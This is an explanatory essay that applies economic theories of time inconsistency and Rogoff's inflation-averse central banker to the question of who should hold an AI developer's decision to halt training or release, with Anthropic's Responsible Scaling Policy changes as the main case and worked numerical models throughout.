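# Appointing a more cautious decision-maker to hold an AI developer's halt decision

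## Why a developer may not keep its promise to halt

An AI developer's halt decision is the decision to stop or delay the training, internal use or release of an AI system on safety grounds. Several leading developers have said publicly when they would halt. Economists who study central banks have long worried that an institution can make this kind of promise in good faith and later have strong reasons to break it. One of their remedies is to give the decision to someone who dislikes the relevant harm more than society as a whole does. Whether AI developers should copy that remedy depends first on what goes wrong without it.

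### Safety frameworks and conditional halt promises

A safety framework is a document that sets out a developer's danger thresholds and what the developer will do when a system reaches them. A threshold usually describes an ability. For example, Anthropic has one for systems that could significantly help people with only a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. Some frameworks also contain a conditional halt promise, a public statement that the developer will halt under stated danger conditions. Typically, the developer promises to halt if a system reaches a threshold before the matching safeguards are ready.

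Anthropic (2023) made such a promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would test a model every three months and after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a margin of about sixfold before the level that worried it. If a test triggered, training could continue only if the next set of safeguards was ready. Otherwise Anthropic would pause and investigate, and would resume only after finding that the test had been too strict or putting the safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

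A developer can easily promise to halt before the dangerous system exists, because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. The promise is harder to keep when, say, a new model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards need another six months, and a rival will release a comparable model next week. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how a company that invests more in safety deploys later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would pay for its next model. The safety argument for waiting also looks weaker than it did when the developer made the promise, because the rival's model will reach the public either way.

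### Time inconsistency

A plan is time inconsistent if it is best for its maker when announced but stops being best once others have acted on it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard example. Society would prefer that nobody build houses on a certain flood plain, but if houses are built there, it would rather pay for dams and levees than let them flood. People would stay away if they expected no protection. However, they can predict that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so unless a law forbids building, they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

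Suppose, using invented numbers, that the owners would together gain 10 from living by the river, levees would cost the public 30, and floods without levees would do 50 in damage. If everyone expects no levees, nobody builds houses there, and society neither gains nor loses. Once the houses are built, spending 30 to prevent 50 in damage is clearly worth it. The owners foresee this and build. They gain 10 and the public pays 30, so society ends up 20 worse off than if the government had been unable to help.

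In the original example, the builders predict what the government will do without any announcement from it. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* retells the example with a promise that flood victims will get no bailout. The public gives the promise little weight because it has seen earlier governments relent once the water went down. This version is closer to the position of an AI developer that has promised to halt. It also introduces credibility, the degree to which others expect the promise to be kept.

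Kydland and Prescott gave the argument a general form. Let S measure how well things turn out for society, x₁ and x₂ what private people do in an earlier and a later period, and π₂ what the policymaker does in the later one. People choose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. A policymaker who waits and picks the best π₂ on the day treats x₁ as settled, and so leaves this term out of the calculation:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

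The first factor is how much the expected later policy shaped earlier private choices. The bracketed term is how much those choices matter to society, directly and through what people do next. Choosing the policy when the time comes gives the best result only if one of the two is zero. This is because no mechanism makes the later policymaker weigh how its choice affects decisions that people made earlier in anticipation of it. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the case against discretion is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil", and they did not blame short-sightedness either.

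By the same formula, time inconsistency is a problem for a halt promise only if somebody's earlier conduct depends on whether they expect the halt, and only if that conduct matters. There is some evidence of both. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because of one of the company's responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the firms they turned down. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks then served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. By the time a halt is due, the recruits have joined and the laws have passed. Going ahead with the model undoes little of that in the short run, while a developer that halts immediately loses money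 and market position.

A developer can break a promise for reasons other than time inconsistency, and the remedies differ. It may never have intended to halt. Handing the decision to somebody else would then do little good, since the company can choose a person who will never stop it. Or the facts may have changed. Better tests may show that a threshold was set too low, or a new defence may make the feared misuse harmless. Breaking the promise may then be the right thing to do, and the people who relied on it might well agree. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by letting the company replace a test that proved too strict. With time inconsistency, the developer was sincere and has learned nothing unexpected, but it still prefers to go ahead. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the developer foresaw the circumstances when it made the promise. If it foresaw them and promised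 anyway, they are hard to count as new information.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's case is unusually well documented because the company keeps earlier versions of its policy online. In version 1.0, effective 19 September 2023, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. A footnote added that danger from other companies' models would not make the same danger acceptable in Anthropic's own. The policy allowed a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

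Anthropic had softened its position on rivals well before 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But in a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. If it lowered the safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

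Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general commitment to halt. It separated the measures Anthropic planned to take whatever other developers did from a more ambitious set that it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the ambitious set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe than if nobody had paused.

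An appendix on competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still present in version 3.4 of July, retains some promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The company will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, for as long as it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case, until it matches them. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the company would lose the most by halting. Anthropic's (2026) notes on an intermediate version from April add that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but outsiders can't rely on this because it doesn't commit the company to pausing.

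Anthropic gave fuller reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. The first was that thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after stronger models were out. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest standard of security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model, as "currently not possible". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, as Futurism reported, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

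Two of these reasons, the ambiguity of the tests and the political turn, look at least partly like real changes in the facts. Anthropic developed new safeguards to comply with its own policy and activated them in May 2025, which is evidence against simple insincerity. But it had considered the argument from rivals in 2023 and rejected it in writing, and by its own later account it had also recognised that the strictest safeguards would probably be beyond a single company. On that point the record looks like time inconsistency, though the evidence for the motives is mostly the company's own word. The case is also milder than the textbook one because, by Anthropic's account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before the promise required a halt.

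Many outsiders saw no such distinction. The writer Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now regarded safety commitments from any AI company as worthless. If that view spreads, developers that have changed nothing will lose credibility too.

Thomas's conclusion that the competitive structure left Anthropic no choice seems too strong, given what the company did nine months later. On 30 November 2026 it announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as pushing back training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*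 (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so a short, voluntary halt need not be ruinous. A long halt, forced by a test result while a rival releases its model, could be far more expensive, and one morning's share price is weak evidence about that case.

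Amodei's essay on the delay also contains a new, very brief conditional promise to halt. He believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition is the company's own belief, so nobody outside could tell whether it had been met, and the people who would have to reach that belief would also bear the losses from stopping.

### Delegation and its alternatives

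Kydland and Prescott proposed fixed rules that are slow to change and simple enough that everyone can see a breach. They suggested that changes might take effect only after two years. Developers could also rely on reputation, keeping a promise now for fear that their later promises won't be trusted. Another option is outside enforcement, such as Thomas's proposal for an industry body, supervised by government, with the power to suspend a model. A safety framework is a weak form of rule if its author can rewrite it and the new version takes effect on the day it is published.

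Rules also make it harder for a developer to respond well to circumstances it did not foresee when it made its promise. Anthropic's difficulty with ambiguous tests shows how quickly such circumstances arise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a member of the company's board contrasted the more flexible new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the story behind that phrase, Odysseus has himself bound so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens, but he also leaves the ship to a crew who cannot hear them.

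Under delegation, the appointers, meaning those who choose and may remove the person or body holding the halt decision, give that decision to a delegate who judges the facts when the moment comes. A delegate who would halt at a lower level of danger than the appointers would is less tempted to go ahead. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff showed that society can gain from a similar arrangement in monetary policy, and several AI developers already have committees or trustees that might serve as delegates. But a delegate more cautious than society will sometimes halt when going on would have been better for society. People then wait longer for any benefits of the system, and a less careful rival may take the lead in the meantime. The question is therefore when giving the halt decision to someone more cautious improves matters, and what society loses by doing so.

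## Rogoff's result on appointing an inflation-averse central banker

Economists have studied the gains and losses from this kind of delegation most fully in monetary policy. Policymakers decide how much inflation to allow, and they can come under pressure to break a promise to keep it low. Workers and firms act on that promise when they agree on wages for the year ahead.

### Why inflation ends up too high

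Unexpected inflation can raise output for a while. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, firms earn more from what they sell while paying the same wages, so they hire more people and produce more. Expected inflation has no such effect, because wages already allow for it. The natural level of output is the level an economy reaches when inflation matches expectations.

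A government may have good reasons to want more output than this. Income taxes and unemployment benefits, for example, can discourage work and leave employment below the level best for society. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, showed how wanting more output leads to high inflation without raising output.

Suppose people expect no inflation. A little inflation does almost no harm when it starts from zero, and the extra output it brings is valuable, so the government creates some. People can foresee this, so it makes no sense for them to expect zero. If they expect a little inflation, the government still gains by creating slightly more than that. Expectations settle only at a rate so high that the harm from any further inflation cancels the benefit of the extra output, so the government has no reason to exceed it. Output is then at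 its natural level, the same as it would have been with stable prices, but society also has the inflation. Economists call this excess inflation the inflation bias.

Barro and Gordon built on an example of Kydland and Prescott's and gave the government in their model the same preferences as the public. Urging this government to keep prices stable still would not help, because once wages allow for high inflation, delivering less of it would put people out of work. Barro and Gordon compared such urging to telling firms to produce more from the same inputs. They meant the model partly to explain the inflation of their own time. The bias toward inflation grows when the natural rate of unemployment rises, and the American rate had risen considerably over the previous 10 to 15 years.

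The most direct remedy is a binding rule. In *Goals, Guidelines, and Constraints Facing Monetary Policymakers* (Fuhrer, 1994), a conference volume, the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer observe that such a rule needs only technicians to apply it, not an independent central bank. Who is in charge starts to matter when the economy suffers shocks that call for judgement.

### The model

Economic shocks are central to Rogoff's (1985) *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. A jump in the price of oil, for example, can cut output after people have signed their wage contracts, and a central banker can limit the loss by letting inflation rise for a while. Rogoff asked what sort of person should have that power. The first version, Rogoff (1983), was subtitled "Inflation Gains Versus Stabilization Costs", after the two sides of the choice.

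A simplified form of the model is enough to show the result. Let y be output, measured from its natural level, π inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expect. Let s be a shock that is zero on average and has variance σ², which is its average squared size. Then

y = π − πᵉ + s

Surprise inflation raises output one for one, and a negative s lowers it. Society's loss is

L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

Here k is how far above its natural level society would like output to be, and λ is how much society cares about output relative to inflation. Squaring the terms makes large misses count for much more than small ones. The central banker has a slightly different loss,

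½[wπ² + λ(y − k)²]

with w greater than 1. A banker with w = 1 would share society's preferences exactly. Economists often call one with a higher w "conservative", which has nothing to do with party politics.

Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, set out the order of moves after the appointment, which is crucial:

1. Society appoints a central banker, whose w everybody knows.
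2. Workers and firms form their expectation πᵉ and sign wage contracts.
3. The shock s hits.
4. The central banker, having seen the shock, chooses π.

The way to solve the model is to start from the last move. By then the banker can change neither πᵉ nor s. Putting the output equation into the banker's loss gives

½[wπ² + λ(π − πᵉ + s − k)²]

The banker picks the π at which a little more inflation would neither raise nor lower this loss. That means setting its derivative to zero:

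wπ + λ(π − πᵉ + s − k) = 0

and therefore

π = λ(πᵉ + k − s)/(w + λ)

Workers and firms know that the banker will do this. They don't know the shock yet, but its average is zero, so the inflation they expect is

πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k)/(w + λ)

Multiplying out, the λπᵉ on each side cancels and leaves wπᵉ = λk, or πᵉ = λk/w. Substituting this into the banker's choice, and then into the output equation, gives the two results:

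π = λk/w − λs/(w + λ)

y = ws/(w + λ)

The first term of the inflation equation, λk/w, is average inflation, which is also the inflation bias. The second term is the banker's response to the shock. Both terms shrink as w rises. A more inflation-averse banker is less willing to use inflation to cushion output, so a larger share of each shock, w/(w + λ), passes through to output. The wish for extra output, k, does not appear in the output equation, so it only raises inflation.

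For example, suppose that λ and k are both 1, that there are no shocks for now, and that the banker shares society's preferences. The banker then sets inflation halfway between what people expect and 1. If people expect zero, the banker chooses 0.5, and if they expect 0.5, the banker chooses 0.75. The banker does what people expect only when they expect 1. Society's loss is then 1, whereas it would have been 0.5 if inflation had been zero and people had expected that. If the banker chose zero inflation when people expected 1, output would fall 1 below its natural level and the loss would rise to 2.

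If a bad shock of s = −1 hits the same economy, the banker with ordinary preferences lets inflation rise from 1 to 1.5, and output falls by 0.5. A banker with w = 3.24 lets inflation rise from an average of about 0.31 to about 0.54, and output falls by about 0.76. With a banker who tolerates no inflation, output falls by the full 1.

### How averse the banker should be

Society has to choose the banker before anyone knows the shock, so the thing to compare is the expected loss. Whatever the banker does, average output stays at its natural level, which falls short of what society would like. This costs λk²/2 under every appointee, so it can be left out. What remains is

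½λ²k²/w² + ½σ²(λ² + λw²)/(w + λ)²

Eijffinger and Hoeberichts divide the loss in the same way and call the two parts credibility and flexibility. The credibility part is the loss from expected inflation. The flexibility part is the loss from shocks, which make both inflation and output unsteady. Raising w always lowers the credibility part, and raising it from 1 or above always increases the flexibility part.

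With λ = k = 1, the expected losses for a calm economy and a more turbulent one are as follows.

| Variance of shocks (σ²) | Banker's weight on inflation (w) | Average inflation | Standard deviation of output | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (same as society) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3.24 (best) | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 (same as society) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
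| 9 | 1.51 (best) | 0.66 | 1.80 | 2.56 |
| 9 | unlimited | 0 | 3.00 | 4.50 |

The best appointee cuts the loss by half in the calm economy but by only about 7% in the turbulent one. An appointee with unlimited aversion to inflation is still better than no delegation in the calm economy, but makes things much worse in the turbulent one. In general, unlimited aversion is worse than no delegation whenever σ² is greater than (1 + λ)k², which is 2 here.

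Choosing the wrong banker also does more harm when the economy is turbulent. The banker who is ideal for the calm economy would bring a loss of about 2.93 in the turbulent one, compared with 2.75 under somebody who shared society's own preferences. Any w above about 2.5 would be worse there than appointing that person. A society that misjudges how turbulent its circumstances are can therefore end up worse off by following Rogoff's advice with the wrong w. The same would be true of an AI developer that chose a very cautious delegate and then met many situations it had not foreseen when it made its promise.

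The best weight is always above 1 because a slightly higher weight lowers average inflation while barely worsening the response to shocks. A banker with society's own preferences already responds to shocks in the way that suits society best, so a small change from that response raises the loss only slightly. Average inflation, though, is well above its best level, so a small reduction lowers the loss by more. For a small increase in w, the gain in credibility is first-order and the loss of flexibility is second-order. In the calm economy, raising w from 1 to 1.1 lowers the credibility part of the loss by about 0.087 and raises the flexibility part by about 0.0006.

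The cost grows as the banker moves further from society's preferences, while the gain runs out because there is less inflation left to remove. The slope of the expected loss shows both effects:

−λ²k²/w³ + λ²σ²(w − 1)/(w + λ)³

At w = 1 the second term is zero, so the loss must be falling. For very large w the first term shrinks roughly in line with 1/w³ and the second only in line with 1/w², so the loss must eventually be rising. Rogoff, who proved the result for his fuller model, put it that the ideal appointee gives inflation "a large, but finite, weight". In the simplified model the best w satisfies

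(w − 1) × [w/(w + λ)]³ = k²/σ²

The left side starts at zero when w = 1 and grows without limit, so there is exactly one solution. The best banker is more averse to inflation when society wants more extra output (a higher k) or cares more about output (a higher λ), since both strengthen the temptation to inflate, and less averse when shocks are larger. A society that is relaxed about inflation needs a stricter banker because people have more reason to doubt its promises of low inflation.

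Eijffinger and Schaling (1995), in *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy*, reached similar conclusions by a graphical method. They added that the best degree of aversion is lower in economies that are more open or have a less stable real exchange rate, which compares the prices of goods at home and abroad. Real data only weakly support the model's more basic predictions. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts looked in nineteen industrial countries for the effects of the natural rate of unemployment, society's preferences, the size of shocks and the output gained from surprise inflation. Only the effect of the output gained from surprise inflation was statistically significant.

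In this model, a rule that kept inflation at zero whatever happened would have the same effect as a banker with unlimited aversion to inflation, with a loss of 0.50 in the calm economy. A perfect rule would reduce the loss to 0.25. It would state in advance how much inflation to allow after every possible shock, so that people expected none on average and the bank still responded to shocks as society wanted. But nobody can list every shock beforehand, and a vague exception for emergencies would bring back the temptation to inflate. Rogoff's banker achieves about three quarters of the improvement that the perfect rule would bring, without requiring such a list.

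### The premises and the doubts about them

The result depends on four premises, each open to doubt: there is a temptation that everyone knows about, people form their expectations before the banker acts, they know the banker's preferences, and nobody can overrule the banker.

#### A known temptation

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, has objected that real central bankers do not try to surprise the public, and that they aim for the natural level of output with no wish to exceed it. In the model, this means that k is zero. Average inflation is then zero under any banker, the best w is 1, and an inflation-averse appointee would make output less stable without lowering average inflation. In the calm economy, a banker with unlimited aversion would double the loss from 0.25 to 0.50. Blinder wrote in *Monetary policy today* that he considered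 the debate over the inflation bias finished, but granted that others might disagree.

This testimony is strong evidence about central bankers, but it is less convincing about the politicians who would otherwise set policy. A modern central banker may feel no temptation because somebody chose the banker, and designed the bank, with that in mind. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, show how a government facing an election can be tempted to raise inflation in ways that voters don't see, because the resulting fall in unemployment makes it look competent. Barro and Gordon pointed to a further motive, unrelated to output, which is that surprise inflation reduces the real value of what a government owes.

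In his essay, Blinder also asks why a central bank should treat unemployment below its target as a loss if inflation stays under control, and he doubts that the United States was harmed when its unemployment rate fell to 3.9%. However, he passes on the economist Alex Cukierman's warning that the inflation bias returns if policymakers mind high unemployment more than low unemployment. A banker who is unsure of the state of the economy, and who fears only that unemployment will be too high, will tend to stimulate the economy a little too much as insurance, and people will come to expect that too.

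If Blinder is right that some people don't want output above its natural level, a government could appoint one of them. With w = 1 and no wish for extra output, such a banker would produce a loss of 0.25, the same as the perfect rule and lower than the 0.37 under Rogoff's banker. Aversion to inflation is therefore a second-best qualification, useful when the government cannot find someone free of the temptation to raise output or remove that temptation by other means, such as an inflation target or a contract.

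#### Expectations that come first

The model has only one round, in which people commit themselves and then the banker acts. In reality, people sign new contracts every year and remember what happened under the old ones, so a government may behave well without a delegate in order to keep their trust.

In Barro and Gordon's account, people expect zero inflation until they see something else, and from then on they expect the high rate. In the example without shocks, a trusted government that creates surprise inflation cuts its loss from 0.5 to 0.25 that year, but its loss is 1 instead of 0.5 every year afterwards. A government that cares enough about later years will resist, but one that expects to leave office soon may not. Restraint is also harder to sustain if people quickly trust the government again. In a companion paper on reputation, Barro and Gordon found that the fear of losing credibility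 can enforce some rules but generally not the ideal one, so the outcome is better than with no commitment but worse than under the ideal rule.

Reputation therefore reduces the need for a delegate, but usually doesn't eliminate it. Reputation is most useful for decisions that come up often. A central bank decides on interest rates several times a year, while an AI developer may have to decide only once or twice whether to halt when halting would be very expensive.

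#### Known preferences

A strict banker can bring inflation down without any loss of output only if people expect it to fall, so they need to know what kind of person is in charge. Dziuda and Pflueger's model keeps the assumption that people know this, arguing that central bank chairs and frameworks tend to last. But people have to infer a person's w from speeches and past decisions, and a candidate who wants the job has a strong incentive to sound tough.

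Appointing an inflation-averse banker can be worse than making no special appointment if people misjudge the banker's preferences. Suppose the calm economy appoints the ideal banker, with w = 3.24, but workers and firms believe the banker has ordinary preferences. They expect inflation of 1 and sign contracts to match. With no shock, the banker then allows inflation of only about 0.47, and output falls about 0.53 below its natural level. With shocks included, the expected loss is about 1.10, compared with 0.75 if society had made no special appointment.

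Something like this may have happened in the United States in the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker brought down very high inflation but caused a deep recession in doing so. In the volume that Fuhrer edited, the economist Gregory Mankiw points to the gap between the inflation that the president's economic advisers forecast for the five years from 1981 and the inflation that followed. He takes this as evidence that even the administration that had appointed Volcker did not believe in his policy, and suggests this disbelief may have contributed to the recession. The fall in inflation eventually showed people what kind of central banker they had. Rogoff's model assumes they know this from the start, so it leaves out the harm done while they are still unconvinced.

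#### No overruling

A government that appoints a strict central banker still has the temptation that made the appointment worthwhile. Once people have signed contracts expecting low inflation, it would like to raise inflation unexpectedly, which the banker would resist. If the government can dismiss the banker or give orders, workers and firms will foresee this and expect high inflation again, so delegation achieves nothing.

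Eijffinger and Hoeberichts treat independence as a matter of degree. In their model, policy follows a weighted average of the banker's preferences and society's, and the weight on the banker's, γ, measures independence. In the notation used above, the weight that actually governs policy is

1 + γ(w − 1)

Independence and aversion to inflation can therefore substitute for each other. The calm economy needs an effective weight of 3.24. If the banker's views count for only half, society can reach that weight by appointing someone with w = 5.48, but if the banker has no independence, the choice of banker makes no difference.

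The formula probably overstates how well weak central banks perform. It assumes that the government and the banker settle on a steady, predictable compromise, but a real government might leave the banker alone in quiet years and intervene just when it matters most. Dziuda and Pflueger give an example of an appointer with mixed motives. President Ronald Reagan publicly supported Volcker and reappointed him in 1983, although Reagan and his team had pressed Volcker at least once not to raise interest rates before the 1982 midterm elections.

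#### Who chooses the weight

All of this also assumes that the appointer wants the best w for society. Dziuda and Pflueger ask what a government would choose if it cared only about being re-elected. In their model, voters compare an incumbent whose competence they can roughly judge with a challenger they know little about. A strict central bank limits the inflation that a mediocre incumbent would bring, which makes keeping the incumbent more attractive. It would also do little to cushion the economy if the challenger turned out to be incompetent, which makes electing the challenger riskier. Both effects help the incumbent, so the government wants the most inflation-averse banker it can get.

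Dziuda and Pflueger find some support for this in 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998, where leaders were more likely to win re-election if the central bank had a stronger mandate for stable prices, though they do not claim that the mandate was the cause. Economists have usually worried that politicians will choose central bankers who are too lenient. If Dziuda and Pflueger are right, politicians may also choose bankers who are too strict. In the turbulent economy, the strictest possible banker brings a loss of 4.5, compared with 2.75 under one who shares society's preferences.

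## What it means for a decision-maker to be more cautious

In Rogoff's model, a banker can be cautious only by putting a higher weight on inflation. People who decide whether to release AI systems differ in more ways. One committee member may vote to halt because she thinks a catastrophe would be worse than her colleagues think, and another because he thinks one is more likely. A third may dislike gambles of any kind. A fourth may agree with the majority on all these points but still vote against them because of different instructions or pay. Each could serve as a cautious delegate, meaning one who halts at a lower level of danger than some comparison party would. But they respond differently to argument and pressure, so appointers need to know which kind they are choosing.

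### Weighing harm more heavily or thinking it likelier

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a system would bring society a benefit of 1, a catastrophe would do harm of 20, and the evidence suggests a 4% chance of catastrophe. The expected harm is 0.8, less than the benefit, so an ordinary board releases the system. Its halt cutoff, the estimated probability of catastrophe above which it halts, is 5%, because at that probability the expected harm equals the benefit.

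A member who counts harm 2.5 times as heavily as the others treats the catastrophe as a loss of 50 instead of 20. At a 4% chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is 2.0, so this member halts, and would do so at any estimate above 2%. A pessimist on the same board counts harm as the others do but thinks the odds of catastrophe are 2.5 times as high. A 4% chance means odds of 1 to 24, so the pessimist's odds are 2.5 to 24, a chance of about 9.4%. The expected harm is then about 1.9, so the pessimist also halts, while still using the ordinary cutoff of 5%.

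The developer then runs a test and gets a result that is four times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. This divides everyone's odds of catastrophe by four.

| Decision-maker | Chance of catastrophe before the test | Expected harm before, as this person counts it | Chance after the test | Expected harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board | 4% | 0.8 (release) | 1.0% | 0.2 (release) |
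| Counts harm 2.5 times as heavily | 4% | 2.0 (halt) | 1.0% | 0.5 (release) |
| Thinks the odds 2.5 times higher | 9.4% | 1.9 (halt) | 2.5% | 0.5 (release) |

Both cautious members change their votes, and at almost the same point. The one with the heavier weight halts whenever the board's estimate is above 2%, and the pessimist whenever it is above about 2.06%. Even this small gap exists only because the example lets society keep the benefit if the catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe would wipe out the benefit as well, a person halts when

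odds × weight × 20 > 1

and it makes no difference whether the 2.5 multiplies the odds or the weight. In a single decision, then, the two kinds of caution are nearly interchangeable, and a vote reveals very little about the reasons for it.

A forecasting record is better evidence of whether someone is pessimistic or weighs harm heavily. Somebody who weighs harm heavily but has ordinary beliefs should forecast about as well as anyone else. If the board gives each of a hundred events a 4% chance and a pessimist gives each a 9% chance, the board expects about four to happen and the pessimist expects about nine. The record has to come from events smaller than catastrophes, such as whether outsiders break a new safeguard within a month. Accuracy on these smaller events is only partial evidence of accuracy on catastrophes.

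The two members also differ when a harm is certain. If a release would definitely do harm of 0.5 and bring a benefit of 1, the member with the heavier weight counts the harm as 1.25 and halts. The pessimist can't overestimate the probability of a certain harm, so counts it as 0.5 and releases. The two also respond differently to argument. If colleagues find a flaw in the pessimist's reasons for expecting a catastrophe, the pessimist should lower the estimate and may change sides, whereas the member with the heavier weight never relied on those reasons.

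A delegate may be more cautious because they think harm is more likely or because they give harm more weight, and the difference affects both what society loses and how long the caution lasts. If a pessimist is right about the odds, someone with ordinary values would also want to halt, so society loses nothing by appointing the pessimist. If the pessimist is wrong, society loses as much from the needless halts as it would from those of someone who weighs harm too heavily. Caution based on an estimate is also more vulnerable to repeated one-sided arguments than caution based on values. A developer's own staff run many of the tests and write many of the arguments that a delegate will see, and many of them will have reasons to want a release when a halt is due. Misleading test results, though, would mislead both kinds of delegate.

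### Disliking risk

Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average. In the example, releasing the system has a 96% chance of a gain of 1 and a 4% chance of a loss of 19, which averages to a gain of 0.2. Halting yields zero for certain. A risk-averse person may well choose to halt, because they give a very large loss more weight than is proportional to its size.

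Risk aversion differs from putting a heavier weight on harm because it also applies to gambles over good outcomes. Suppose the choice is between two safe models, one certain to bring a benefit of 0.9 and the other equally likely to bring 0 or 2. Someone who only weighs harm heavily picks the second, which has the higher average benefit, while a sufficiently risk-averse person picks the first.

Halting can also have an uncertain outcome. If this developer halts, a rival might release a comparable system that brings the same benefit but has a 5% chance of the same catastrophe. Halting is still worth zero on average, but the outcomes are now more spread out than if the developer had released its own system. A risk-averse delegate would therefore release, and so would one who counts harm 2.5 times as heavily. Anthropic made an argument of this form in February 2026, when it said that a lone pause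 might leave the world less safe. The argument depends on the rival going ahead whatever the developer does.

Central bankers often use "caution" in another sense, to mean doing less when they are unsure what their actions will achieve. The economist William Brainard gave the classic argument for this in 1967. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) shows how this kind of caution can be self-defeating. Suppose a shock is about to push inflation below target and the bank, unsure how powerful an interest-rate cut will be, makes a small one. People who foresee the small cut expect lower inflation, which lowers inflation further, so the bank has to cut again. In the simplest version of the model, if people saw the shock coming, the bank ends up moving real interest rates by exactly as much as a bank that ignored the uncertainty, and inflation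 is further from its target.

Dupraz and colleagues conclude that society would do better to appoint a banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does, even though this banker would overreact to shocks that nobody foresaw. An AI developer's appointers could run into a similar problem. Halting is a large and unfamiliar step with uncertain effects on staff, investors and rivals, so appointers who simply look for a cautious person could choose someone who is reluctant to halt. When the promise calls for a halt, a person who dislikes acting under uncertainty may instead ask for one more test or delay the release by a week.

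### More cautious than whom?

Rogoff compared his central banker with society as a whole. Most models of the time gave the government the same preferences as society, so comparing the banker with the government would have given the same result. A company's preferences can differ from society's, so it matters whether its decision-maker is compared with the company or with society.

Suppose most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders, and the company's appointers count only 8 of the 20 units of harm. Their cutoff for halting is a 12.5% chance of catastrophe, while society's is 5%. At 8%, the appointers would release and society would halt. A delegate who weighs harm 2.5 times as heavily as the appointers do counts it as 20 units, as society does. The appointers would see this delegate as very cautious, but the delegate's weight on harm is ordinary by society's standard.

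A delegate who weighs harm as heavily as society does removes the conflict of interest between the company and everyone else, with no loss of flexibility for society. Time inconsistency is a separate problem, which would remain even if the company shared society's preferences. Rogoff's proposal for dealing with it requires a delegate who weighs harm more heavily than society does, and so more than 2.5 times as heavily as these appointers. Extra caution starts to have a downside for society only above society's own weighting. If the appointers already worry about harm more than society does, as those at a safety-minded nonprofit may, choosing someone more cautious than themselves could take the delegate well past the best level of caution.

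Political pressures may also make a government more short-sighted than the public, as Mash (2000) notes in *The Time Inconsistency of Monetary Policy with Inflation Persistence*. He considers a banker who is more patient than society, meaning one who discounts future losses less. When inflation tends to persist from one year to the next, appointing this banker lowers average inflation and improves the response to shocks, whereas Rogoff's banker worsens that response. Patience may be valuable for a similar reason in whoever holds an AI developer's halt decision. A halt costs the developer money at once, but the harm it prevents may be years away, so a patient person could be more willing to halt without thinking any particular harm worse or more likely than others do.

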